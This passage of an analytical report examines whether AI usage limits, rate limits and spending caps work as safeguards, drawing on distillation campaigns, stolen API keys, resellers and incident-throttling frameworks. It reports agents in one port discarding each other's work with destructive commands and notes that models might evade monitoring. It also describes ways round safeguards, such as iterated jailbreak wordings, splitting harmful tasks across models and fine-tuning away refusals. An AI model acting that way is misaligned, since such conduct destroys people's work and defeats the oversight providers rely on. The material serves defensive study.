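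Feedback seems to explain much of the difference. AISI found that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget. On hacking tasks, the older models AISI tested gained less from larger budgets, while models from November 2025 onwards benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators normally allow. AISI also notes results from METR, another evaluation organisation, which suggest that very large budgets may not help on some software tasks.

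A long run can also waste tokens after the agent has made a fatal mistake. AISI and the security company Irregular measured cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It was high at small budgets, fell as the budget grew and then rose again. A person with a fixed quota therefore gets the most from it by stopping each run near the budget where cost per success is lowest and starting a new one.

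### What fits within a real allowance

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) puts the original at 535,496 lines and estimates that a small team would have needed a full year. The port took 11 days. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing code and others looking for faults in it, and a test suite with a million checks showed what still failed. Sumner supervised for most of that time and changed the agents' instructions when they went wrong. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so this is a company's account of its own product, although Claude Code has run on the new version since June.

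Willison (2026) quotes the usage before the new code was merged as 5.9 billion uncached input tokens, 690 million output tokens and 72 billion tokens read from the cache. This would have cost about $165,000 at API prices, which Anthropic's employees don't have to pay.

The table compares this and the earlier examples with the monthly spending caps of Anthropic's lowest and highest standard API tiers.

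| Task | Cost at API prices | Number that fit in $500 | Number that fit in $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercise, up to 50 million tokens | about $10 | 50 | 20,000 |
| Attempt at The Last Ones with Opus 4.6 | about $85 | 5 | about 2,350 |
| Solution to Erdős problem 126 | $154 to $249 | 2 or 3 | 800 to 1,300 |
| Bun port | about $165,000 | 0 | 1 |
| All of Epoch AI's attempts with Astra | over $220,000 | 0 | 0 |

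The lowest cap rules out only the jobs in the last two rows, and a customer could still try a 20-hour network attack five times a month. The rate limit is no obstacle to any of these jobs. The lowest tier's allowance for Opus 5.5 is 2 million uncached input tokens a minute, and the port's uncached input would take about 49 hours to send at that rate. At the 30,000 a minute that Anthropic allowed its lowest tier earlier in 2026, it would have taken 137 days, so a low enough rate limit can delay a very large project.

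Subscriptions are harder to place in the table because Anthropic doesn't set their quotas in tokens or dollars. As an illustration, if a $200 plan gave a month of use worth $2,000 at API prices, it would cover 23 attempts at The Last Ones and about 1% of the Bun port.

When a quota resets, users can also spread a task over several periods. If a task costs C and the quota allows Q a month, an agent that can save its progress needs about C/Q months. The most expensive Erdős solution, at $1,384, would take three months under a $500 monthly cap. The Bun port would take more than 27 years, or 33 months if the cap were $5,000. For a patient user, a quota is therefore a delay, and whether the delay matters depends on the task. Three months matters little for a mathematical problem, but it may give a company time to fix the weakness an attacker was relying on.

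### Why a fixed limit weakens

Suppose an operator chose a spending cap because it was below the cost of some dangerous task. The cap would become less protective each year if the task became cheaper. If the cost falls by a factor of g each year, a task that costs C today will fit within a cap of Q after ln(C/Q) / ln(g) years.

In *The Price of Progress*, a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that g is between 5 and 10. They used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of running whole benchmarks in science, mathematics and software engineering, then tracked the cost of reaching a given score among the best-value models. They attribute a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. At these rates, a job the size of the Bun port would fit within a $500 cap in 2.5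 to 3.6 years, if the trend lasted that long and applied to that kind of work.

According to the same paper, running the newest models on these benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Although a fixed sum buys more of last year's capability over time, it may buy less use of the best current models. A cap therefore still somewhat limits anyone who needs the newest model at its highest setting.

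Other data suggest a slower decline. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compared posted prices with benchmark scores across the whole market and found that the price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The uncertainty range is wide, from 10% to 59%, and the price index did not fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. At 40% a year, the cost of the Bun port would take 11 years to fall within the $500 cap.

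A model that reasons at length can cost less per token and still cost more per task, so the price per token alone doesn't show what a task costs. The first version of Zhu's paper, in August, included a result on the price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew it in November because the data can't show whether that price rose or fell. This is mainly because the data include only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses. Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, whom Zhu cites, estimate that the same performance has become about thirteen times cheaper each year since 2023, but Zhu's data can't test that estimate either. So there is currently little evidence that tasks have stopped getting cheaper.

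How strict a cap is depends more on the cheapest way to do a task than on the average market price, because a user on a budget can choose the cheapest model that is good enough. DeepSeek V4-Pro came out five months after Opus 4.5 and did about as well on AISI's narrow hacking tasks. On the tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50. V4-Pro did much worse than Opus on The Last Ones, however, so the saving did not extend to that test. Exactly how fast prices fall is therefore uncertain and varies with the task, but it would be unwise to rely on a dollar cap staying equally strict for several years.

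A quota set in tokens does not grow when prices fall, unless the operator raises it. It still becomes less restrictive when newer models need fewer tokens or fewer attempts. By the formula above, a 95% chance of at least one success takes 299 attempts when p is 1%, 29 when p is 10% and 5 when p is 50%. A better model can therefore reach a 95% chance in 5 attempts when its predecessor could not in 200. AISI finds that newer models generally solve harder tasks, succeed more consistently and sometimes use fewer tokens, though they do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

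### Volume and severity

A quota would be a better safeguard if harmful tasks needed more tokens than harmless ones. AISI's measurements relate token use to the length of the work, and long work is often harmless. The Bun port used almost 79 billion tokens, including cached tokens, to produce a program that behaves much like the old one. The same number would be enough for nearly 800 attempts at The Last Ones. Any quota large enough for the biggest legitimate projects would therefore also allow many attacks, and one small enough to prevent a single attack run would interfere with ordinary programming.

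Agents can do some harm with almost no tokens. About two minutes into the main translation work on Bun, one copy of Claude ran a command that sets aside unsaved changes, and another ran one that brings them back. Then a copy ran a four-word command that discards such changes. The agents were interfering with one another's work because several of them shared the same files. Sumner stopped the problem by forbidding those commands, and a smaller token budget would not have prevented it. An agent with access to a company's live database could delete it with a command about as short.

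In other cases, discovery uses most of the tokens and the harm comes afterwards. An agent may use 50 million tokens to find a flaw in a widely used program, and a quota might stop that search. Once the attacker has a working exploit, running it against another victim may take a few hundred tokens, or none if an ordinary script can do it. A quota on the agent then doesn't limit how many people the attacker can harm.

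## What usage limits do prevent

A lot of harm comes from doing something thousands of times, or from a fault that runs for hours before anyone notices. Usage limits help against both, especially when the provider is also watching for abuse, but they can't stop harm that takes a single short command.

### Limiting losses

Usage limits most clearly prevent financial loss. An agent stuck in a loop that costs $10 a minute would spend $36,000 over a 60-hour weekend. A $500 cap keeps the loss to about $600 even if it takes effect ten minutes late. The same cap limits what a thief can spend with a stolen key. In both cases, the cap stops the spending without anyone having to work out what went wrong first.

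A limit on each task can stop a loop sooner. Ansari lists one that Anthropic was testing in May 2026, which caps the tokens an agent can use on a task, however many steps it takes.

Usage limits also withstand some methods that defeat content-based safeguards. Clever wording can get a malicious request past a filter, but not past a limit that only counts tokens. Providers also let customers fine-tune some models, which means training them further on the customer's own examples, and this can remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Ansari notes that fine-tuning can't remove an account's rate limit, because the limit is outside the model.

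### Work that needs volume

Some harms grow with the number of outputs. Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin (2023), in *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI*, point out that the speed at which people work used to limit misinformation campaigns, and that AI can produce manipulative content much faster. They list rate-limiting communication as one remedy.

The effect of a provider's rate limit on such a campaign depends on how much output it allows. In May 2026, Anthropic's lowest tier allowed between 8,000 and 80,000 output tokens a minute, depending on the model, and its highest standard tier allowed up to 800,000. If a personalised message takes 200 tokens, 8,000 tokens a minute is enough for 57,600 messages a day, and 800,000 is enough for 5.76 million. The lower limit cuts the size of the campaign by 99% but still allows a large one. Rate limits also restrict only messages that the model writes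 individually. A spammer who sends everyone the same text needs a single request, so a limit set by the email provider or social network would restrict the spammer more.

People can also copy a model by sending it many questions and training their own model on the answers. Suppose this requires a million answers of 1,000 tokens each, or a billion output tokens. Generating them would take 87 days at 8,000 tokens a minute and about 21 hours at 800,000. Anthropic has separate limits for batch requests, and in May even its lowest tier could queue 100,000 requests at once, so ten full queues would be enough for the million answers.

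Money is the tighter constraint here. At an illustrative price of $25 per million output tokens, the answers would cost $25,000, which would take 50 months to spend under a $500 monthly cap. By then the copied model would be long out of date and would have lost its value to the copier, so a delay of this length amounts to prevention.

Automated trial and error is harder to slow. An attacker may try hundreds of wordings of a forbidden request until one gets past the model's safeguards. Each attempt uses few tokens, so limits on tokens and spending hardly matter, and a limit of 50 requests a minute still allows 72,000 attempts a day. Repeated attempts are risky for the attacker because the provider may notice one of them.

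### Combining limits with detection

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the provider detects it with probability d and immediately bans the account. Let S be the chance that the attacker succeeds before the ban. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d), it fails without the provider detecting it, and the attacker is back where they started. So

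S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

and solving for S gives

S = p / (p + d − pd)

A successful attempt counts even if the provider detects it, because the ban comes too late. With p = 1% and d = 5%, S is 0.01 / 0.0595, or about 17%. The attacker would need 100 attempts on average to succeed, but the ban usually comes much sooner. Without detection, d is zero and S is 1, so the attacker eventually succeeds and a usage limit affects only how long that takes.

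The usage limit doesn't appear in the formula because the ban is immediate. In practice, staff may need time to review a warning, and the attacker can keep trying while they do. If the review takes a day and the account can make m attempts a day, the chance of success rises to

1 − (1 − S)(1 − p)^m

The table uses the same values of p and d.

| Attempts allowed a day | Time to a 95% chance of success with no detection | Chance of success if the ban comes a day after detection |
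|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 days | 25% |
| 100 | 3 days | 70% |
| 1,000 | about 7 hours | almost 100% |

When an attacker can make 1,000 attempts a day, detection is nearly useless, because the attacker has almost certainly succeeded by the time anyone acts on the warning. If a usage limit cuts that to 10, the same detection system and staff stop three in four attackers.

This suggests a way to act on uncertain warnings. When the system flags an account that can make 1,000 attempts a day, the provider can automatically cut it to 10 until staff have reviewed it. An attacker's chance of success then falls from near certainty to about 25%, while a customer flagged by mistake is slowed for a day but keeps the account. In a related method from the research literature, which Ansari counts as a variant of rate limiting, the system scores how far an account's behaviour over time deserves trust and tightens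 or loosens the limit to match.

These figures assume that attempts are independent, with the same p and d each time, and that success and detection are independent within an attempt. Real attackers learn from refusals, which raises p. Repetition looks suspicious, which may raise d. Success and detection are probably linked, because a well-disguised request is both more likely to work and less likely to be noticed. S is also sensitive to the values of p and d. If p rises to 10% and d stays at 5%, S rises to 69%. If a skilled attacker with a p of 1% gets d down to 0.1%, S is 91%. The formula also covers only one account, and an attacker may be able to replace a banned account.

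A strict limit can make an attack harder to investigate, because it spreads the attempts over a longer time. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, according to Ansari. If an attack took three months, the logs would cover only the last third of it. A provider that relies on slowing attackers down therefore needs to keep its logs longer.

### Throttling during an incident

Providers can also tighten limits after something goes wrong. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe how a developer could respond when a deployed model turns out to be dangerous. They borrow a four-stage process from cybersecurity: prepare, monitor, act, then restore service and learn from the incident. For the third stage, they list five kinds of restriction, which a developer can combine.

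Providers have since adopted something from each of the five kinds. The table's last column draws on Ansari's May 2026 review of documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS.

| What the developer restricts | Examples | What providers had by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block some users, or keep access only for approved ones | Anthropic can throttle, suspend or terminate a customer's access |
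| Frequency | Cap prompts per hour, or the total number of users or applications | All four set quotas |
| Capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the model's memory, limit its autonomy | All four filter outputs or offer customers a filter |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, limit access to tools | Anthropic and Google have policies on prohibited uses |
| Availability | Shut the model down | OpenAI gives notice before it retires a model, which is not an emergency stop |

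These documents describe what the companies can do but not how often or how quickly they have done it. Anthropic doesn't publish its full criteria for throttling or suspending customers, and Ansari found no documented way to appeal.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend matching the restriction to the danger. They consider output filters especially suited to blocking dangerous biological or chemical designs. They also say that limiting how often a model can be used can reduce the scale of an incident, for instance by slowing the production of misinformation.

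In a fictional example of this, a company raises the number of prompts customers can send per hour. Agents that used to hit the cap several minutes into each hour can now keep working, and businesses adopt them widely. Then journalists discover that a political opposition is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. A separate network of agents turns out to be stealing trade secrets about computer chips, and nobody knows who is directing it.

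The company restores a cap on prompts for everyone except customers it has already approved as safety-critical, such as emergency services and energy firms. It contacts other safety-critical customers about switching to fallback systems. Over several months it identifies the attackers and adds more restrictions, then lifts the cap.

A general cap makes sense here because the company knows that something harmful is happening at volume but not which accounts are responsible, which it would need to know to ban them. The story is also a warning to providers that loosen their limits for commercial reasons. The old cap had made these agents impractical, but apparently nobody had intended it as a safeguard, so nobody considered what raising it would allow.

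The company in the story learns of the problem from the press, and real monitoring may not do much better. O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to collect more data than they can easily review and to struggle to avoid both false alarms and missed attacks. They also expect skilled attackers, and perhaps the models themselves, to evade standard monitoring. Because automated systems can fail quickly, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that some restrictions take effect without waiting for a person.

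An ordinary rate limit reduces the damage done before somebody responds. If a problem starts at midnight and staff notice it at eight in the morning, an account limited to 50 requests a minute can send at most 24,000 in that time, compared with 1.92 million for an account limited to 4,000 a minute.

These limits work only if the developer controls access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework because developers can't enforce most of the restrictions once anyone can run a copy.

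### Ansari's ratings

Ansari assesses rate limiting alongside 19 other ways to govern AI systems at the point of use. The study started with 27 candidates and kept those that had support in the academic literature, had relevant evidence in a provider's documentation, and differed in practice from the rest. Six of the 20 monitor what a system does, seven verify that information about what it does is true, and seven, including rate limiting, enforce restrictions.

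Ansari first rates how ready each mechanism is, on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative. Rate limiting is one of 15 mechanisms in the top category. This rating means only that a major provider already runs the technology commercially, as expected for a tool that every provider uses to share out its chips.

The ratings against adversaries are more informative. Ansari considers 12 types of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles. A developer trains the model, a deployer runs a service with it, a user sends it requests, and a fine-tuner modifies it. The highest level of capability is that of a state. The ratings for rate limiting are:

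| Adversary's capability | Developer | Deployer | User | Fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Not applicable | Adequate | Adequate | Not applicable |
| Medium | Not applicable | Partial | Partial | Not applicable |
| High | Not applicable | Partial | Partial | Not applicable |

The success-before-ban formula would predict the fall from adequate to partial, since a more capable adversary succeeds more often per attempt and is harder to detect. Ansari rates every mechanism inadequate at least once except rate limiting and the cryptographic signing of an agent's tool calls, which lets the provider check that nobody has altered them. Ansari rates output filtering inadequate against five of the 12 types.

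Ansari rates 17 of the 20 mechanisms inadequate against a state-level deployer and none adequate. Rate limiting gets a partial rating, while the other six mechanisms that enforce restrictions are among the 17. Ansari's reason is that a quota sits at a boundary the deployer still has to cross to reach commercial scale. This reasoning is doubtful. Most of the other mechanisms fail in Ansari's analysis because a state can run models on its own equipment, and in that case it doesn't need to cross a provider's boundary. The partial rating seems justified only if the state needs a model that it can use only through a provider.

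The ratings are also one author's judgements. A second rater, an engineer who hadn't seen Ansari's ratings, assessed the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms. The two agreed exactly on five, including rate limiting, and differed by one step on the other two. Ansari reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and without that credit the figure is 0.53. With only seven mechanisms, changing a single rating moves the result by about 0.13.

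The adversary table matters more for judging rate limits as a safeguard, but nobody re-rated it. Ansari based it on documentation and published research, not on attacks against services with rate limits, so a rating of "adequate" doesn't correspond to any measured reduction in harm.

### The cost to heavy users

A low limit for everyone mostly affects honest customers. If a service has a million accounts, 100 of them malicious, and 5% of accounts reach the limit, malicious accounts make up at most 100 of the 50,000 affected, or 0.2%. The rest might be programmers with large projects, researchers, or security teams searching their own software for the flaws an attacker would look for.

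Detection also produces more false alarms for heavy users. If a system wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, a person who sends 50 requests a day has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm that day, while an agent that sends 3,000 has about a 95% chance. A provider that banned every flagged account would soon lose most of the customers who run agents.

A sudden restriction does more harm as customers come to depend on a model. O'Brien and colleagues warn that this dependence could make developers reluctant to impose one, especially if inconvenienced customers might switch to a less cautious competitor. Exempting critical customers reduces the harm, but the provider has to know in advance who they are, and the exempt accounts become more attractive to steal. In another of their fictional cases, a company withdraws its model completely because it fears hackers would take over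 approved customers' accounts.

Tightening limits only for flagged accounts is less burdensome than setting a low limit for everyone. In the example with p = 1% and d = 5%, automatically cutting flagged accounts to 10 attempts a day stops as many attackers as holding every customer to 10. But the attackers who succeed will do so sooner, so a low limit for everyone is still better when delay is valuable, such as when a company needs time to repair a flaw.

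## Many accounts, resold access and stolen keys

A usage limit applies to an account, so someone with N accounts has N times the allowance. Someone copying a model might want a billion tokens of its answers. At 8,000 output tokens a minute, collecting them would take 87 days with one account but one day with 87 accounts. Someone with 50 accounts, each capped at $500 a month, can spend $25,000 in a month, which would take more than four years with a single account.

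For anyone willing to open many accounts, the real limit is the cost of obtaining them and of replacing the ones the provider bans. Suppose a person wants R requests a day. Each account allows q requests a day, costs c dollars to obtain and lasts T days before a ban. The person needs R/q accounts at any one time and has to replace R/(qT) of them each day, so the accounts cost

Rc / (qT)

dollars a day, on top of the price of using the model. The table uses invented figures for someone who wants a million requests a day.

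| Requests each account allows a day | Cost of an account | Days before a ban | Accounts in use | Cost of accounts per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 | 30 | 1,000 | $33 |
| 100 | $1 | 30 | 10,000 | $333 |
| 1,000 | $10 | 30 | 1,000 | $333 |
| 1,000 | $10 | 3 | 1,000 | $3,333 |

Cutting the limit tenfold raises this person's costs exactly as much as making accounts ten times more expensive. Honest customers, though, run into a low limit every day but pay to open an account only once. By the same formula, a usage limit adds nothing to the cost if accounts are free. A provider that raises its limits for commercial reasons also makes each account more useful to an abuser. At 4,000 requests a minute, one account can send as many requests as 80 accounts could at 50 a minute.

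Replacement accounts also make bans less effective. An attacker with a 17% chance of succeeding before an immediate ban, as in the earlier example, has about a 96% chance if they can use 17 accounts one after another.

### Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026

Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. Together they had more than 16 million exchanges with it, which broke Anthropic's terms and its ban on commercial use in China. The companies mostly wanted to copy Claude's skill at coding, using tools and reasoning through long tasks.

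| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic noticed | What linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Hundreds of accounts of several types | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Traffic that moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release | Metadata, infrastructure and timing that matched its public product plans |

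Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts come to about 670 per account. Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests a minute in May 2026, enough to send 670 in less than 14 minutes. If each exchange cost 10 cents, all 670 would cost $67, far below a $500 monthly cap. A programmer who runs agents can easily make more than 670 requests in a day, so the average account in these campaigns would not have stood out as a heavy user.

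The average combines very different cases. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came from hundreds of accounts, so each account averaged at least 3,400 even if there were nearly a thousand. A single account sending 50 requests a minute could have made DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in about two days.

Limits on the number of requests don't explain why there were so many accounts. At 50 requests a minute each, three accounts could have sent all 16 million in about 74 days, although token limits would have slowed them if the requests were long. Anthropic's description suggests two better explanations. Spreading the traffic made it harder to detect, and having many accounts made bans ineffective, because another account took over whenever Anthropic closed one.

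The companies got access through resellers, which sell access to Claude and other models that their customers can't buy directly. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated requests from other customers. The resellers' accounts were spread across Anthropic's API and the cloud companies that also offer Claude, so no single company could easily see the whole operation.

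A pattern across accounts revealed the campaigns. Anthropic describes hundreds of coordinated accounts sending variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Each prompt looked harmless on its own. Counting each account's tokens, however accurately, would not have revealed this pattern.

### Replies and doubts

Anthropic says it identified the three companies with high confidence, in some cases because other firms had seen the same people doing the same things on their services. It describes the evidence but did not publish the underlying data, so outsiders have to take the figures largely on trust. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the company has consistently favoured export restrictions to slow China's progress in AI, and Anthropic's post presents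 the campaigns as a reason to restrict chip exports.

Other doubts are about whether the copying was wrong rather than whether the accounts existed. Fortune (2026) reported that it is difficult to say where standard industry practice begins, and analysts told CNBC, in a report relayed by MEXC, that the line between legitimate and illicit distillation can be blurry. Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method that AI companies routinely apply to their own models.

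China's Ministry of Commerce later denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and argued that distillation is common in both countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* describes this as the Chinese government's first direct response to American accusations about Kimi K3, a model Moonshot released in July 2026. The ministry was answering a later accusation than Anthropic's, and its general denial doesn't address the payment records or metadata.

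Anthropic made a second, larger disclosure in September. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that it covered seven laboratories and the use of fraudulent accounts, stolen credit cards and stolen API keys. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) puts the total at nearly 200 million exchanges across five campaigns, about twelve times the February figure. Some of the increase may come from better detection, but any changes Anthropic made after February did not make distillation on this scale impractical.

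According to ClawBeat, some campaigns described in the second disclosure bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers. A company that does this gets Claude's answers without sending any requests, so account limits don't apply to it.

### Projects that repackage free access

Many services offer some free use through a website or an installable program. Hou and colleagues studied software that turns this free use into an API that any other program can use. They found 513 such open-source projects, with 1,588 separate access paths to 64 AI services. Of these projects, 93% were created in 2026.

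The software can select or rotate accounts on 304 of the paths (19.1%). If its operator has ten free accounts, programs that use the API can draw on all ten allowances through one connection. Some paths need no registered account. The researchers traced one that used the access ChatGPT offers to visitors who haven't signed in, so the provider has to apply its limit to something other than a registered account.

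Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could obtain, 58 explicitly prohibit at least one of these practices. The table counts services that prohibit a practice outright or restrict it under certain conditions.

| Practice | Services that restrict it, out of 62 |
|---|---|
| Automated access | 57 |
| Redistributing the service | 50 |
| Getting around usage limits | 49 |
| Sharing accounts | 48 |
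| Holding several accounts or claiming free allowances repeatedly | 35 |

These restrictions give a provider grounds to close an account but don't stop its owner from opening another. Oddly, fewer services mention holding multiple accounts than any of the other practices, even though it multiplies a quota most directly, but terms that don't mention it don't necessarily permit it.

The study excludes access paths that rely solely on paid subscriptions, developer APIs or models running on the user's own machine, so it doesn't measure the kind of resale that Anthropic described. It covers only projects on GitHub, and its automated search kept only those compatible with at least one of three common types of API. Because the researchers examined code rather than traffic, the 19.1% measures how often the software can use several accounts, but not how many operators do so or how much inference they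 obtain.

Most of the projects also seem to have few users. About three-quarters have fewer than ten stars, GitHub's version of a "like", and the ten most popular have 89% of all the stars. A provider might therefore disrupt much of this activity by blocking a few projects, at least until people copied them. Copying is already common, as 90 of the projects share code history with at least one other.

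Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of opening fraudulent accounts, but DeepSeek has the same problem with its own service. Hou and colleagues single out four sources of free inference, and DeepSeek's website is the most common, used by 105 projects. In April 2026, the maintainer of one of these projects complained that people were registering DeepSeek accounts in bulk and using his software to relay other people's requests.

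Figures from outside the study suggest that fake sign-ups are common. Hou and colleagues cite an analysis by the payments company Stripe, which suspected multi-account abuse in 7.4% of customer sign-ups at AI companies. They also cite the coding-agent company Kilo Code, where attackers opened thousands of accounts to claim free credits, then resold the accounts or routed other people's requests through them.

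The researchers notified all 64 services. They recommend that providers check a user's eligibility for free access at the point where the model runs, limit the reuse of login credentials, and watch for coordinated use of free allowances across accounts.

### The theft of METR's key

A thief with a stolen key doesn't need to open an account or build up a history. The key comes with the victim's limits, which are high if the victim is an established customer.

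In March 2026, attackers stole an API key from the evaluation organisation METR and used it for three weeks. METR (2026) values the stolen usage at about $600,000. A researcher had put the key on a personal server, and a flaw in an app running there left it open to the internet for several days. METR didn't have to pay for the usage because the AI company had given it the credits for free.

The free credits also help explain why the theft lasted so long. METR had no bill to limit its spending, and at the time it couldn't set a spending limit on this kind of key. Its staff were used to running large evaluations and seeing many rate-limit errors, often spurious ones. Their internal dashboard didn't show all users when requests were hitting those limits. A sudden stream of these errors therefore looked like ordinary work at METR, though it would have been a useful warning at a small company.

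The thieves used about $28,600 worth of inference a day, or $20 a minute. A $500 cap would have stopped them after 25 minutes. METR couldn't have worked under a cap that low, but a $50,000 cap would still have limited the theft to less than two days. A usage limit would have prevented most of the loss even if nobody had detected the theft.

METR has since added spending alerts to keys where possible, though unlike a cap, these don't stop requests. It has also set up monitoring for unusual use and shortened the life of some credentials, so a thief has less time to use them.

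The stolen key gave access only to public models. METR also holds keys to unreleased models and to models without their usual safeguards, and it keeps those keys under tighter controls. If thieves obtained one of them, having access at all would matter more than how much they could use the model. In May, METR received a warning about a second group that seemed to be after money and might have been seeking access to advanced models. METR found no sign that this group obtained any non-public data.

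### The market in resold access

Demand for cheap AI lets thieves profit from stolen keys. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026) describes resellers offering access at discounts that sometimes reach 70% to 90%. Kirk works for Okta, which sells identity and login software. Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nobody can profit by buying access at full price and reselling it at such a discount. Resellers therefore look for stolen keys or free credits.

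Unit 42 estimates that resellers can generate tens of millions of requests a day. It responded to cases in which resellers used stolen credentials within minutes of their exposure, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before the victim discovered the theft. Kirk also mentions an organisation with a bill of nearly $1 million, which may be the same case, and describes a software architect who learned of a theft only when he opened a bill for $25,000.

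Stolen credentials are plentiful. Okta examined data that criminals had taken from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and released in August 2026. It contained dozens of valid API keys and thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI companies. A session token keeps a user logged in, so a thief who has one doesn't need the password.

Other resellers rely on promotional offers. One called Poison Claude pooled the $100 credits that AWS gives to new customers, and a configuration error revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. At an AI video company with free trials, Okta recorded over 105,000 sign-up attempts in one month from 251 internet addresses. That is an average of more than 400 attempts per address, so a limit on sign-ups from each address would have blocked most of them, at least until the attackers found more addresses.

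Okta and Palo Alto Networks both sell products that protect against the thefts they describe. Their cases are evidence that such thefts happen, but the cases come from the companies' own investigations and can't show how common theft is among all customers.

Resale also makes monitoring harder, because when hundreds of people share one reseller's accounts, the provider sees a mixture of their requests. Unit 42 says many buyers are just developers looking for a lower price. Their ordinary work can hide a malicious buyer's requests. Kirk adds that when criminals use stolen AI access in another attack, that attack is much harder to trace to its source.

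Both companies recommend spending limits, which would reduce the victim's loss, as they would have at METR. But a limit doesn't help if the thief can change it. Unit 42 warns that attackers who take over a privileged developer's account can create new keys, remove billing limits and turn off alerts. It advises companies to review every account that can adjust a spending limit.

Kirk also suggests restricting each key to a known range of internet addresses. This comes closer to a hard restriction than a spending limit does, because a thief outside that range can't use the key at all. An agent inside the company's network could still use a key it finds there.

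### Linking accounts and checking who opens them

To restore the effect of a usage limit, a provider has to work out which accounts belong together. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Since the campaigns, Anthropic has built tools to look for coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts and classifiers to recognise the kinds of request distillers make.

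A provider has to link nearly all of a large operator's accounts to bring the operator back under one limit. If an operator has 1,000 accounts and the provider makes 950 of them share a single allowance, the other 50 keep their own, so the operator still has 51 times what one account allows. Linking is still useful when it misses some accounts, because the provider can ban the 950 it found, and the operator then has to pay for replacements.

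The provider will also link some accounts by mistake, because colleagues may pay with the same company card and thousands of students may use one university network. The provider does less harm if it makes a suspicious group share one limit until staff have reviewed the accounts, rather than banning everyone in it. But students in a class linked by mistake would still each get less use than they should.

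Stronger verification raises the cost of each account. Anthropic says that people most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened the checks there. Part of the attraction is the start-up credits, which Kirk reports are worth up to $100,000 at Anthropic and up to $350,000 at Google. When credits are that large, a provider can justify spending an hour checking each applicant, which it couldn't do for a free chat account.

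For ordinary sign-ups, Kirk recommends passkeys, which replace passwords with a credential that is difficult to share or create in bulk. Okta has not seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracks, but this is weak evidence that they work, because fraudsters have little reason to use passkeys while so many services accept an email address. Some providers also ask for proof of identity before they grant access to certain models, which limits who may use a model as well as how much they may use it.

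A provider can't see accounts at other companies, so it can't link them. A banned reseller can move to another AI company or a cloud service, and a person with one legitimate account at each of five providers has five allowances. Anthropic now shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities so that they can recognise the same operators.

Anthropic is also working on changes that would make Claude's answers less useful for training another model without making them worse for customers. If such changes prove possible, they would work as well against 24,000 accounts as against one, and perhaps also against people who buy transcripts.

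### Detecting misuse across sessions

Some harmful work takes so few requests that an attacker can stay below any practical quota. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks that split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. A strong model with safeguards answers the questions, and a weaker model without safeguards combines the answers.

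The researchers needed questions that a weak model couldn't answer and a strong one would refuse. They generated thousands of candidates and kept about 1%, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions on biology and a smaller set on cybersecurity. Each attack could make at most twelve calls to the strong model per question. Asked directly, GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the biology questions, because it refused nearly all of them. The best ordinary jailbreak, which uses prompts meant to persuade the model not to refuse, raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%.

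Twelve requests are too few for a usage limit to matter. But the attacker's benefit depended on how capable the unprotected model was on its own. One large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, answered 73% of the questions alone and did no better with GPT-5's help. Both models are now old, and multiple-choice questions measure knowledge more than the ability to carry out an attack, so the percentages are weak evidence of the danger from current systems. The method for detecting such attacks is more relevant here.

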